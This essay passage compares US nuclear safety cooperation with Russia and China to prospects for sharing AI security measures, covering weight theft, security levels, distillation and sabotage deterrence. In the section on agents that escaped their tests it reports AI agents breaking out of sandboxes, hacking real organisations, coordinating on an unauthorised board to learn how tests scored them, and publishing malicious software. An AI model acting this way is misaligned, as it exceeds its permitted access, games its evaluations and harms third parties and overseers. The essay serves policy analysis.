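The next project, TOBOS, took AMIS from the laboratory to the 12th Main Directorate, the military organization that looks after Russian warheads. The directorate's specialists tested versions for storage sites, road vehicles and trains at a defence ministry research centre in the north of Saint Petersburg. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency also took part. Sviridov thinks this was the only WSSX project that actively involved both the laboratories and the military on each side, and after it ended the Russian defence ministry began to use some of the technology at its own facilities.

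These monitors can help when a government must quickly find out whether a warhead is missing. The Stimson Center describes a hypothetical anonymous online report that a warhead and its driver have disappeared during road transport. An electronic record of the container could help the warhead's owner check the report. The record would not stop an officer who already had the warhead from using it.

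The two governments renewed WSSX in 2000, but by 2003 its funding and list of permitted topics were shrinking. Officials on both sides had become reluctant to approve contracts because they disagreed about who would be liable if something went wrong. The Russians also wanted a more formal agreement for some of the work. Eventually the specialists met once a year to exchange papers.

Most of this history comes from people who took part and were proud of it. In *The Human Dimension*, Kassianova and Hecker (2023) call personal relationships and trust integral to the work. Siegfried Hecker helped start that work as director of Los Alamos. Participants like him may overstate the role of friendship and understate the role of money. Yuri Barmakov, who directed VNIIA, said more frankly that curiosity and "materialistic interest" first drew his institute in, when even modest contracts were a great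 help. VNIIA sent the Americans 54 project proposals in October 1994 and signed its first eight contracts four months later.

### China: visits, a request and a narrow programme

Contacts with Chinese weapons scientists began earlier. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces them to July 1978, when a Chinese delegation visited Los Alamos, mainly to discuss basic physics. The delegation included Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist from Shanghai whose links to the weapons programme were little known even in China. Six months later Harold Agnew, who had hosted the delegation, shared a buffet dinner in Washington with a physicist he knew as K. C. Wang. Agnew said he was interested in "defense science", but he did not know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb.

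Agnew, who wanted every nuclear state to have PALs, later agreed to visit China if he could see the nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Yang arranged it, and Agnew became the first Westerner to go there. He walked through the tunnels and told his hosts he was interested in geology. He took rock samples home for American scientists, who wanted them to interpret seismic signals from Chinese tests.

Regular exchanges started in 1990, and Ding counts nine American trips by 1999. Yanliang Pan writes in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that Yang arranged for American laboratory scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities. What they learned about the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. In return, the Americans offered knowledge of how to account for nuclear material and verify arms control agreements.

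China also asked for PALs after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of June 1989, when at least one general refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters. That refusal gave the government an obvious reason to want locks that could stop its own officers from using nuclear weapons without permission. The same kind of danger had led American officials to speak to Moscow in the 1960s. But the Clinton administration refused China's requests because it was worried about its own warhead secrets.

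The weapons laboratories arranged a visit in 1994, and that July Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the energy department to set up scientific contacts between the American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) describes the resulting programme. Prindle managed Sandia's China projects, so she knew the programme well and had an interest in its survival. The programme's main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Officials from six American agencies oversaw the work, and the United States sent no money to China.

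The main project was a demonstration of material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A), planned for July 1998 at a civilian nuclear institute outside Beijing. The Chinese would provide a vault, nuclear material and instruments to measure it, and the Americans would provide sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. Scientists from the two countries specified the equipment together.

They also held a workshop on controlling exports of nuclear technology in August 1997. Eighteen Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours to Beijing to attend. The American embassy valued the contact because it had no other access to the military side of China's nuclear institutions.

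Other proposals failed. In 1996 the Americans suggested that the two countries jointly study seismic signals from mining, so that neither would mistake a mine blast for a nuclear test. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined, because the data might help others work out the power of past Chinese explosions. The institute had good reason to worry, given what American visitors were learning about the tunnels. The Soviet Union had faced a similar problem in 1988 and worked out a technical solution with the Americans. It had fewer secrets to protect then, because it was a party to the treaty that required the measurements.

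American and Chinese specialists never finished a common glossary of technical terms during these years. Two engineers who use the same word differently can believe they have agreed on a safety procedure when they have not. The Russians and Americans had also decided they needed a glossary at their first meeting in 1993.

### The Cox report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether two satellite companies had improperly helped China with its rockets. The inquiry grew to cover the nuclear weapons laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee's five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously adopted a classified report on 30 December 1998, and a public version appeared on 25 May 1999. In it, the committee accused China of stealing classified information on seven American warheads,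 including the W88, which arms the Trident II submarine missile.

The committee also suggested that American and Chinese weapons scientists were meeting without proper controls. Di Capua (1999), who worked at Livermore, replied in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* that elaborate controls had been in place from the start. Prindle's description, published before the controversy, supports him on this point, though it does not prove that every scientist followed the rules.

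Some committee members and outside experts questioned the committee's conclusions, according to the Arms Control Association. China denied stealing anything and said plenty of information about American weapons was publicly available. In an assessment published the same year, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues called the accusations "spectacular" and challenged in detail the committee's claims of theft.

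Hecker also rejects the idea that China built its arsenal mainly by theft, noting that China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. Those tests show that China could design warheads without visiting American laboratories. They are weaker evidence on whether China stole the design of the W88, an American warhead much smaller and more advanced than anything China had in the 1960s.

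The political damage occurred regardless of which side was right. An advisory board to the President called the energy department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy", and Congress created a new agency within the department to oversee the weapons laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *China* also describes an FBI investigation of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos, who later pleaded guilty to mishandling secret data. Prosecutors never charged him with spying. The laboratory exchange with China stopped.

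### Cooperation with China after 1999

When cooperation on nuclear security resumed, it stayed further from the weapons than before. In January 2011 the US and Chinese governments agreed to build a training centre near Beijing, with laboratories and space to test security equipment. It opened in 2016. According to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014), the physicist Hui Zhang wanted the weapons laboratories to resume their own exchanges, beginning with less sensitive work that would benefit both countries.

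Universities and private groups took over some of the contact. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) summarizes a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, partly on protection against nuclear terrorism. Since 2018, the Nuclear Threat Initiative has held unofficial talks with a Chinese arms control association and the state centre that runs the site near Beijing. These talks have outlasted official engagement, and they let experts compare risks and get to know one another. An unofficial group could not agree to anything like TOBOS, which needed the Russian military to open its own test sites.

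### Whether the cases compare like with like

| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Formal basis | An agreement between governments, signed in 1994 | Letters between departments and laboratories, 1994–1995 |
| American money for the other side | Contracts with its weapons institutes | None |
| Work closest to the warhead | Removing explosive from warhead parts; monitoring containers | Guarding nuclear material in a vault |
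| What the United States refused | High-speed computers | PALs |
| How it ended | Money and permitted topics shrank from about 2003 | Suspended after the Cox report |

China and Russia sought different things, which complicates Ding's comparison. China asked for a lock that goes inside a warhead, whereas TOBOS monitored containers from the outside, and Russia already had its own coded locks. There is no public evidence that any American lock went into a Russian warhead, so Russia may have done no better than China at obtaining American PALs. Both countries also received American help with guarding nuclear material. Some of the difference that Ding attributes to trust may reflect how close each device was to the warhead.

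American work with Russia was more sensitive than the demonstration in a civilian vault with China. It included a monitor for real warhead containers and a still more sensitive workshop on dismantlement. American officials allowed the monitor and the workshop only after years of contact, as Ding would expect.

The solvent is a problem for his idea of complexity, which combines sensitivity with the need for tacit knowledge. The two do not always occur together. Livermore's specialists could pass on most of their idea in a presentation, so it required little tacit knowledge, but it was sensitive because it concerned what happens inside a warhead. A container monitor has software and sensors that take skill to build but reveal little about the weapon. Regular contact is almost certainly necessary for passing on tacit knowledge, since people acquire it by working together. When a secret can be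 stated in one sentence, contact only makes the two governments more willing to let it be shared, and an alliance or a shared enemy could do that too.

American help to France, which is not one of Ding's four cases, supports this distinction. French and American specialists held regular safety talks from 1972, which fits his theory. But when Robert Galley asked for advice on three warhead triggers, French engineers already had the skills to use it without long training. The main obstacles were American law and Henry Kissinger's bargaining. President Nixon had also decided to help France before the safety talks began, so in that case political will led to contact.

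In Russia it is harder to establish whether cooperation between the laboratories came before government approval. The laboratories held symposia before they had a formal agreement, and White thinks the trust built there made the negotiations quick. President Clinton did not sign his main directive on scientific cooperation with the Russian weapons laboratories until March 1996. This is good evidence that contact between engineers can do more than carry out what governments have already decided. However, Presidents Bush and Yeltsin had given nuclear aid a legal basis in June 1992, before the Russians raised the subject of dismantlement at Los Alamos.

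The Soviet collapse also changed Russia's reasons for cooperating. Its laboratories could not pay their staff, and it had thousands of warheads to move and dismantle. Olga Vorontsova of Arzamas-16 adds that Russia now had to consider the possibility of terrorists among its own employees, which had been unthinkable in Soviet times. China had no comparable emergency and received no American money. Even if Chinese and American engineers had trusted one another as much as the Russians and Americans did, Chinese officials would have had less to gain by opening their sites. Voznyuk denies that money was the main reason for Russian cooperation, and he may be right about the scientists. His claim is less plausible for the institutes, which needed the contracts to survive.

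Politics also cut short the Chinese exchange, whose formal laboratory programme lasted only from 1995 to 1998. The Russians and Americans took six years to get from the Joint Verification Experiment to WSSX, and almost twelve to reach the workshop on dismantlement. At the same pace, the Chinese programme would not have reached anything as sensitive as a lock before the Cox committee reported. But the administration refused China's request for PALs several years before that report, so the committee cannot have caused the refusal. Weak technical ties could explain it, as could the sanctions and distrust that followed Tiananmen.

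The cases are consistent with a narrower version of Ding's argument. Regular contact may well be necessary for sharing a device that requires a lot of tacit knowledge, since no case here shows near-strangers doing so. There is much less evidence that more contact would have persuaded the United States to give China a PAL. A better test would compare the same device in China and Russia, for example by asking whether American officials would have let Sandia exchange container monitors with the Chinese weapons academy in 1998.

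### How the same contacts can leak secrets

Ding concludes from these cases that engineers can share complex safety devices only if they meet often and talk fairly freely, but that such meetings are also a good opportunity to learn secrets. Visitors do not have to steal anything to do so. Agnew's hosts watched him collect his rock samples and let him take them home.

A government can reduce the danger by approving topics, assigning escorts and requiring written reports, as both countries did in the Chinese exchange. But an engineer who must follow a script may be unable to answer an unexpected question that would have revealed a fault in the other side's design. Under strict controls, the two sides also take longer to build the trust the work needs. Hagengruber thinks heavier government involvement damaged the Russian programme. He also blames Americans who exploited it for profit and the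 "nuclear tourism" of visitors with no real work to do, which made the Russian security service more hostile.

Di Capua had much evidence of controls, but he could not prove that Chinese scientists had never learned anything they should not have. The gain from an exchange is equally hard to prove, because nobody can count prevented thefts. But a single suspected leak can lead to a congressional inquiry, so an official who approves another visit risks a good deal of blame for little credit, even when the visit would make both countries safer.

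## Where the nuclear comparison holds and fails for AI

American governments refused to give China the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock for nuclear warheads. Some Americans have since proposed inventing a similar lock for artificial intelligence (AI), and perhaps sharing it with China and Russia. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), called for a PAL for AI. CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China* mentions that he was also a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress.

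In 2021 the commission proposed something close to Matheny's idea. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, recommended that the defence and energy departments fund research on features that stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming an AI weapon. The United States could then share these features with Russia and China "if appropriate". The commission thought that both countries were likely to field AI weapons with less testing than American ones, and that a malfunction could escalate a conflict. This reasoning applies the first premise of the shared-danger argument to AI weapons.

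American officials described PALs, the locks on nuclear weapons, to Moscow in 1961–1963 but shared only the idea. In an endnote citing PALs as a precedent, the commission wrote that the United States had shared the technology itself with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. This error makes the precedent look stronger than it is, because describing a simple switch is much easier than handing over an advanced device.

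The commission also doubted that a PAL for AI existed. It wanted a technology that would make unauthorized or accidental escalation less likely without making the weapon much better at fighting. A coded lock does not make a bomb more powerful, but a technique that makes an AI system follow orders more reliably also makes it more useful to a military. When a technique shared to make an AI system safer also makes it more powerful, the gain is called capability spillover.

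### What the lock would lock

A PAL works because a nuclear weapon does its damage at one moment, and its arming signal must pass through a circuit that engineers can interrupt. An armed drone, the kind of weapon the commission had in mind, has a similar moment when it fires, so a coded lock could work there in much the same way.

The AI models that companies sell to the public have no such moment. The same model may write a wedding speech, repair a hospital's software and help somebody break into a bank, all within a minute. Engineers could put a lock in at least three places:

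- on the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, by encrypting the file so that a thief cannot run it without a key;
- on the service through which customers use the model, by checking who they are and what they ask for;
- on the model's actions, by requiring a person to approve anything that could do serious damage.

Each of these locks has to open far more often than a PAL. A warhead can stay locked for thirty years and still deter, while a model that nobody can use is worthless to the company that trained it. If a company's model receives 100,000 dangerous requests a day and its filter stops 99.9 per cent of them, 100 still get through. A PAL disables the weapon after a few wrong codes, but a customer whose request is blocked can reword it and try again, or open another account.

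The three nuclear dangers have rough counterparts in AI:

| Nuclear danger | Nearest AI danger | Nuclear measures | Nearest AI measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes a warhead | A spy or hacker copies the weights | Guards, vaults, PALs | Isolated computers, limits on copying, encryption |
| An officer fires without orders | An employee or customer misuses the model | PALs, the two-person rule | Joint approval for access, screening of staff and requests |
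| A warhead detonates in an accident | A system acts outside its instructions | Environmental sensing devices (ESDs), insensitive explosive | Isolated tests, limited access to tools, human approval |

### Stolen warheads and copied weights

Model weights are the best target for a thief because they contain the result of all the money and computing that went into a model. RAND (2024), an American research organization, cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights could run a model like these for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or pieces of words, and ignore any restrictions its developer had placed on customers. Matheny co-wrote an interim version of RAND's report in 2023.

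Until the weights leave the building, guarding them is a lot like guarding uranium. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, so a thief needs time to send them out. The developer can make this take longer by limiting the speed of the connection, which serves the same purpose as the steel vault in the imaginary institute. At a gigabyte a second, a thief could send out a two-terabyte file in about 33 minutes. At 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft would take about 230 days.

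The comparison fails once a thief has a copy of an AI model's weights. A stolen warhead is missing from its bunker, and troops can try to get it back. Stolen weights are still on the owner's computer, and recovering one copy achieves nothing if the thief has made ten more. Nuclear plants can detect theft by checking their inventory, but the same check on weights would show nothing missing. A developer can track who opened the file and how much data left the network, but has to notice the theft while it is happening.

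A PAL also needs to delay a thief only until loyal troops recover the weapon, while encryption on stolen weights has to hold for as long as the model is dangerous. That may not be long, because others may be able to build an equally capable model within two years. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

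Ideas are even harder to guard than weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied how developers could protect the methods that make models better or cheaper to train. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief may not need to steal a file, because a colleague can explain some of these methods in conversation. French scientists could similarly have saved years of work if an American had told them which warhead trigger to avoid.

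### How well developers guard their weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts in 2024, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies, to work out what it would take to keep weights from different attackers. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security firm whose chief executive was one of the authors, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking them. The report then defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one below. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to ideas in July 2026 and described what each level would require:

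| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | What guarding ideas at this level requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security practice |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Good industry practice |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal classification of data, separate networks, programmes against insider threats, checks on suppliers |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking services | Isolated and shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, limits on travel and communication |
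| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | Stricter versions of the measures at level 4 |

No developer has to publish its level, so outsiders mostly guess. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, and that a few advanced ones might be doing some of the work for level 4, but made clear that this was a personal impression. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most leading developers might already have the measures for the lower levels.

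If these guesses are right, a determined foreign intelligence service could probably steal the weights of most leading American models. The second premise of the shared-danger argument, that the helper knows how to reduce the danger, is then only partly true. American companies could teach others to keep out criminals, but they may have no tested method for keeping out a major power. This need not rule out help, since the Pentagon told Moscow about coded locks before using them widely itself, although it already had a working lock to describe.

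The highest levels of security could also prevent the contact needed for one side to help the other. American and Russian engineers needed years of meetings before they could test each other's warhead monitors. A company that follows the advice for level 4 or 5 would restrict where its researchers travel and whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, even amateurs. Companies could send security staff who know little about how their models work, but those staff might be unable to answer the other side's questions.

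### Rogue officers, employees and customers

The closest counterpart to a rogue officer is an employee who copies a model or uses it for personal ends. Nuclear practice transfers quite well here. A developer can require two people to approve access to the weights and run background checks on everyone with access. It can also let staff use the model without letting them read the whole weights file. RAND thought this practical because most work with a model does not require full access. A permissive action link (PAL) similarly lets a crew hold a weapon without being able to fire it.

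The comparison fits customers less well. Only the President can authorize the use of an American nuclear weapon, so everyone else is unauthorized. An AI company may have millions of authorized customers, and it has to judge what each of them is doing. Someone who asks how a virus infects cells could be developing a vaccine or a weapon. A coded lock can verify that a person has permission to use a model, but not what the person will do with the answer.

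A PAL also depends on someone above the crew keeping the code. An AI company's executives have no one above them in that role unless a government takes it on. If the executives wanted to misuse their model, a lock whose code they held would not stop them, just as a PAL would not stop a bomber crew that held the code.

### Accidents and agents that escaped their tests

An ESD keeps a fire or a fall from arming a warhead. Developers also try to prevent accidents when they test AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. They run the agents in a "sandbox", a computer environment that is supposed to have no way out.

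LawAI (2026), a research institute on law and AI, notes that within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain agents. The best-known case began on 11 July, when OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

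Anthropic had similar trouble with tests it had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that three of the company's models had broken into real organizations since April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

These incidents resemble nuclear accidents in one respect, because nobody at either company ordered the attacks. But an agent with hacking skills may search for a way around its safety devices, which a burning warhead does not do. The earlier example of two barriers, each failing once in a thousand accidents, assumed that their failures were independent. If the same skill works on both barriers, an agent that gets through the first might have, say, a one in ten chance of getting through the second. The pair would then fail once in ten thousand times instead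 of once in a million. A third barrier of the same kind may help very little.

Nuclear designers could also define what counted as safe, as in the American one-in-a-million standard, and laboratories could study weapon safety with physics and experiments. An AI agent's behaviour depends on its task, its tools and what other agents are doing, so even after it passes a thousand tests, its developer may know little about how it will behave in a situation the tests left out.

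### Whether one country's failure endangers another

An AI containment failure can cross a border more easily than a nuclear accident can. The agents that reached Hugging Face needed only an internet connection, and developers all over the world use the company's servers. Anthropic's malicious package went onto PyPI, a public software library that programmers in any country can download from. The same mistakes in a Chinese lab could have put Chinese agents on American computers.

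These accidents have so far done little damage compared with a nuclear explosion, so the first premise is weaker for them than it was for Soviet missiles, at least if each case is judged by the harm it did. It is more worrying that a government might mistake an accident for an attack, as Ding feared in the nuclear case. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), the attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

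For a week, then, even the company that ran the agents didn't know what they had done. If the agents had broken into a Chinese electricity company during a confrontation over Taiwan, Beijing would have had good reason to suspect the American government. An honest denial from Washington might have been worthless, since American officials would not have known the truth either. Governments would reduce this danger more by warning each other early about such incidents than by using any lock.

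States may also fear one another's successes. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rivals might take extreme preventive action against the United States if they saw its AI development as a severe enough threat, even if the capabilities they feared turned out to be impossible. They suggest that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Better technical controls would not calm this fear and might even increase it, because a rival would fear a powerful system that reliably obeys Washington.

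### Models with no secret to guard

Russia had storerooms full of uranium that it wanted to keep from thieves, but DeepSeek and several other leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. RAND points out that once a model is public, securing particular copies no longer has any value. An American offer to help guard these published weights would therefore make no sense.

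Publishing a model's weights also removes most of the other safeguards. A developer can refuse a customer's request on its own service, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model at home and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse. The developer cannot recall the copies. If American officials thought a published Chinese model was dangerous, they would have to persuade the developer not to release the next one. They would be asking for restraint, which has little to do with helping the developer with security.

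Part of the comparison still holds. Chinese developers may hold unreleased models, and every model is secret before its release. The tests that failed in 2026 would have been just as dangerous if the companies had later published the models involved, because a faulty sandbox lets agents out regardless of who owns the weights. For a developer that publishes its models, help preventing accidents therefore makes more sense than help preventing theft.

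### Private owners

In all the nuclear cases, a government owned the weapons. When Kennedy wanted locks on the weapons in Europe, he signed an order. When Russia accepted protective blankets for its warheads, the army that received them also ran the trains that carried the warheads. But the most advanced AI models in the United States belong to companies, which compete with one another and with Chinese developers. An American official who wanted to share a defence might first have to persuade the company that invented it to let others use it.

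Companies also have different reasons for secrecy. A state hides its security arrangements from enemies, while a company may also hide its security failings from customers and investors. RAND accepted that developers could not responsibly reveal everything about their security, but argued that policymakers needed to understand what protection particular measures provided. Without that understanding, a government could not tell whether its own companies were secure, let alone assure a rival that they were.

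In *Locked Down*, a commentary on how governments may take control of advanced AI, Leicht thinks companies' answers about security will not satisfy officials because the answers are uncertain and temporary. A company may say, for example, that getting past its defences would take a while. Such limits alone are a weak reason for alarm, since nuclear safety standards are also probabilities and a PAL, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, only delays a thief. But the Pentagon sets its own standard and can send mock attackers to test whether a site meets it. A government that relies on a company's estimate has less evidence that the defences work.

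Money is less likely to be the obstacle for AI companies than it was in Russia, where guards went unpaid. A rich company may still underspend on security, because strict rules slow its researchers and a competitor without such rules could get ahead. Companies may also be unable to implement the strictest measures alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some protections at levels 4 and 5 might require help from the developer's own government.

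### When the recipient is the suspected thief

American officials in the 1990s feared that Iran or Iraq would buy Russian uranium. Russia did not want to lose the uranium either, so the helper and the recipient wanted to stop the same thieves. In AI, the state that might receive American help is also the one Americans most suspect of stealing.

A rival can copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Each question may look like ordinary use. In September 2026 Americans accused Chinese rivals of copying model outputs. Keeping the weights on an isolated computer does not prevent distillation, because the copying goes through the service that the company sells.

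Sharing the defence would be awkward even if the accusations were false. John McNaughton could describe a PAL in public because a thief who knew about the lock still needed the code. A system that detects distillation looks for suspicious patterns of questions, and somebody who knows the patterns can avoid them. If an American company explained its detector to a Chinese company, it might have to replace the detector. The Cox report showed that suspicion can end an exchange whether or not anyone proves a theft.

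Criminals who steal models still threaten both countries. A gang could use a model stolen from either country to attack hospitals in the other. Ordinary defences against criminals, at about level 3, may be easier to share because they reveal less than a distillation detector and would still leave both governments' spies with a fair chance of getting in.

### A rival that wants the weakness to remain

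In 1962 the United States gained nothing from a Soviet missile that a rogue officer could fire, but AI rivals may have a reason to want each other's systems to stay vulnerable. The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" sets out the reasoning. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang of the company Scale AI, and discussed it with Kevin Frazier on the Lawfare Daily podcast in March 2025 (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025).

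The proposal for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM) adapts mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, each state could sabotage the others' most important AI projects. A state that wanted to dominate the others by building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might not try because it would expect them to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

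For this to work, each side must be able to see roughly what the other is doing and reach the computers it uses. If the United States helped China secure its data centres, it would give up some of its ability to spy on them and disrupt them. The third premise of the shared-danger argument, that a state loses less by sharing than it gains in safety, could then be false even if the shared technique revealed nothing about American models. China would also have reason to be suspicious, much as Pakistan did when Americans who offered to protect its weapons were also planning how to disable them.

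The same paper calls for keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors, partly by securing model weights. This conflicts only partly with MAIM, which relies on states being able to sabotage each other's AI projects. A state could make the weights very hard to copy while leaving a data centre's power lines exposed to attack. But a hacker who gets deep enough into a system to ruin a training run can often copy files as well, so blocking that access would protect against theft but also weaken deterrence. MAIM is a proposal, and governments may not behave as it assumes. A government that believed its rival was about to win might attack rather than be deterred.

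### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, chose among them by reading titles, abstracts and introductions, and added others from their reference lists. She excluded works that made no recommendations or did not look closely enough at a nuclear case.

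Works that compare AI with nuclear technology fall into four groups, on the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions, and safety rules within countries. Few writers in these groups think a nuclear policy can simply be copied. Many people have suggested a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most writers who examine the idea stress that software is harder to inspect than uranium and changes faster than an agency can adapt.

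Hatz records five main criticisms of the comparison:

- AI has uses throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon has one.
- AI is digital and hard to detect.
- Private companies do much of the research.
- People disagree about how dangerous AI is.
- The technology develops quickly and in directions nobody can predict.

She replies that the comparison can be useful despite these differences. Nuclear strategy provides concepts, such as deterrence, that help people state exactly how AI competition differs. Failures in nuclear diplomacy can also serve as warnings. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of the works concludes that rivals will likewise reject AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. The history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since governments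 once seriously considered some very bold ones.

This is a reasonable defence of studying the comparison, but if similarities and differences both teach lessons, it could justify comparing AI with almost any history. Hatz's selection also favours the comparison, because a critic who dismissed it without studying a nuclear case in detail would not be among the 43. Her review describes how researchers use nuclear history but does not assess whether their advice was good. Some of the researchers she reviews warn that history cannot be rerun to check what would have happened otherwise.

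Very little of this research is about helping a rival. The review covers the subject in one paragraph, on Ding's study, which it describes as offering lessons about whether a PAL for AI is feasible. Another of the 43 works, a 2022 model of a technology race by Stafford and colleagues, is indirectly relevant. It found that investment in safety can increase risk because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. American officials had the same worry about Soviet locks in 1962, when they asked whether safer missiles would spend more time on alert. Missiles can be taken off alert when a crisis ends, but a developer cannot take back model weights published too early.

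## What AI rivals could share, and what governments have agreed

A government cannot take back a safety technique once it has explained it to a rival, so it has to judge beforehand how much more powerful the technique would make the rival's AI, an effect called capability spillover. The coded locks for nuclear weapons that American officials described to Moscow did not make Soviet weapons more powerful, but many AI safety techniques also make AI somewhat more capable.

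### How a safety technique makes a model more powerful

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make a model behave as they want. The model writes several answers to a request, people choose the ones they prefer, and further training makes the model write more answers like those. If people reject every answer that explains how to build a bomb, the model learns to refuse such requests. If they also prefer clear answers that do what the customer asked, the model becomes more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that the procedure works with any values. It can train a model to favour freedom and equality, or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.

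Sharing tests for dangerous capabilities can help a rival make its model more dangerous, even though tests seem safer to share because they only measure what a model can already do. Suppose testers give a model 100 hacking tasks and it completes 10. When they let it plan in steps, retry after a failure and use better tools, it completes 40. The higher figure is more realistic, because a determined criminal would use the same techniques. A rival that received only the tasks would therefore underestimate how dangerous its own model is. Sharing the techniques as well would correct this, but it would also teach the rival how to get four times as much hacking out of its model. Even the tasks alone can help a rival improve its model, since a developer can use them as training exercises.

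*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of such a trick. Telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, so testers found the instruction valuable. Developers have since built it into some of their products.

A third, less direct route is through research into the inner workings of models. Researchers do this work to find out whether models are safe to use, and in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. RAND notes that efficiency is especially valuable to developers short of computing power, including Chinese ones that cannot buy the best American chips.

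In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, suggests a rule of thumb for deciding what to share. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The rule is sensible, but nobody has a scale for comparing the two percentages. A rival may also use a safer model for more tasks. If "25 per cent safer" means that each task is a quarter less likely to end in a serious accident, the total risk could still rise if the rival gave the model over a third more tasks (1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33). This is the AI version of readiness risk. In one of RAND's examples, China puts a slightly safer but still unreliable system to military use, where it might spark a crisis.

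### Four areas of cooperation, compared by risk

Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions about any proposal for rivals to work together on AI safety:

- Would it advance what the most powerful AI systems anywhere can do?
- Would it help the rival in particular to catch up or get ahead?
- Would it expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a computer network that a hacking test imitates?
- Would it give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software?

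They apply the questions to four kinds of work. Verification covers ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing went into training it. Protocols are written rules of good practice. Infrastructure covers the computers and software safety researchers use. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
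|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

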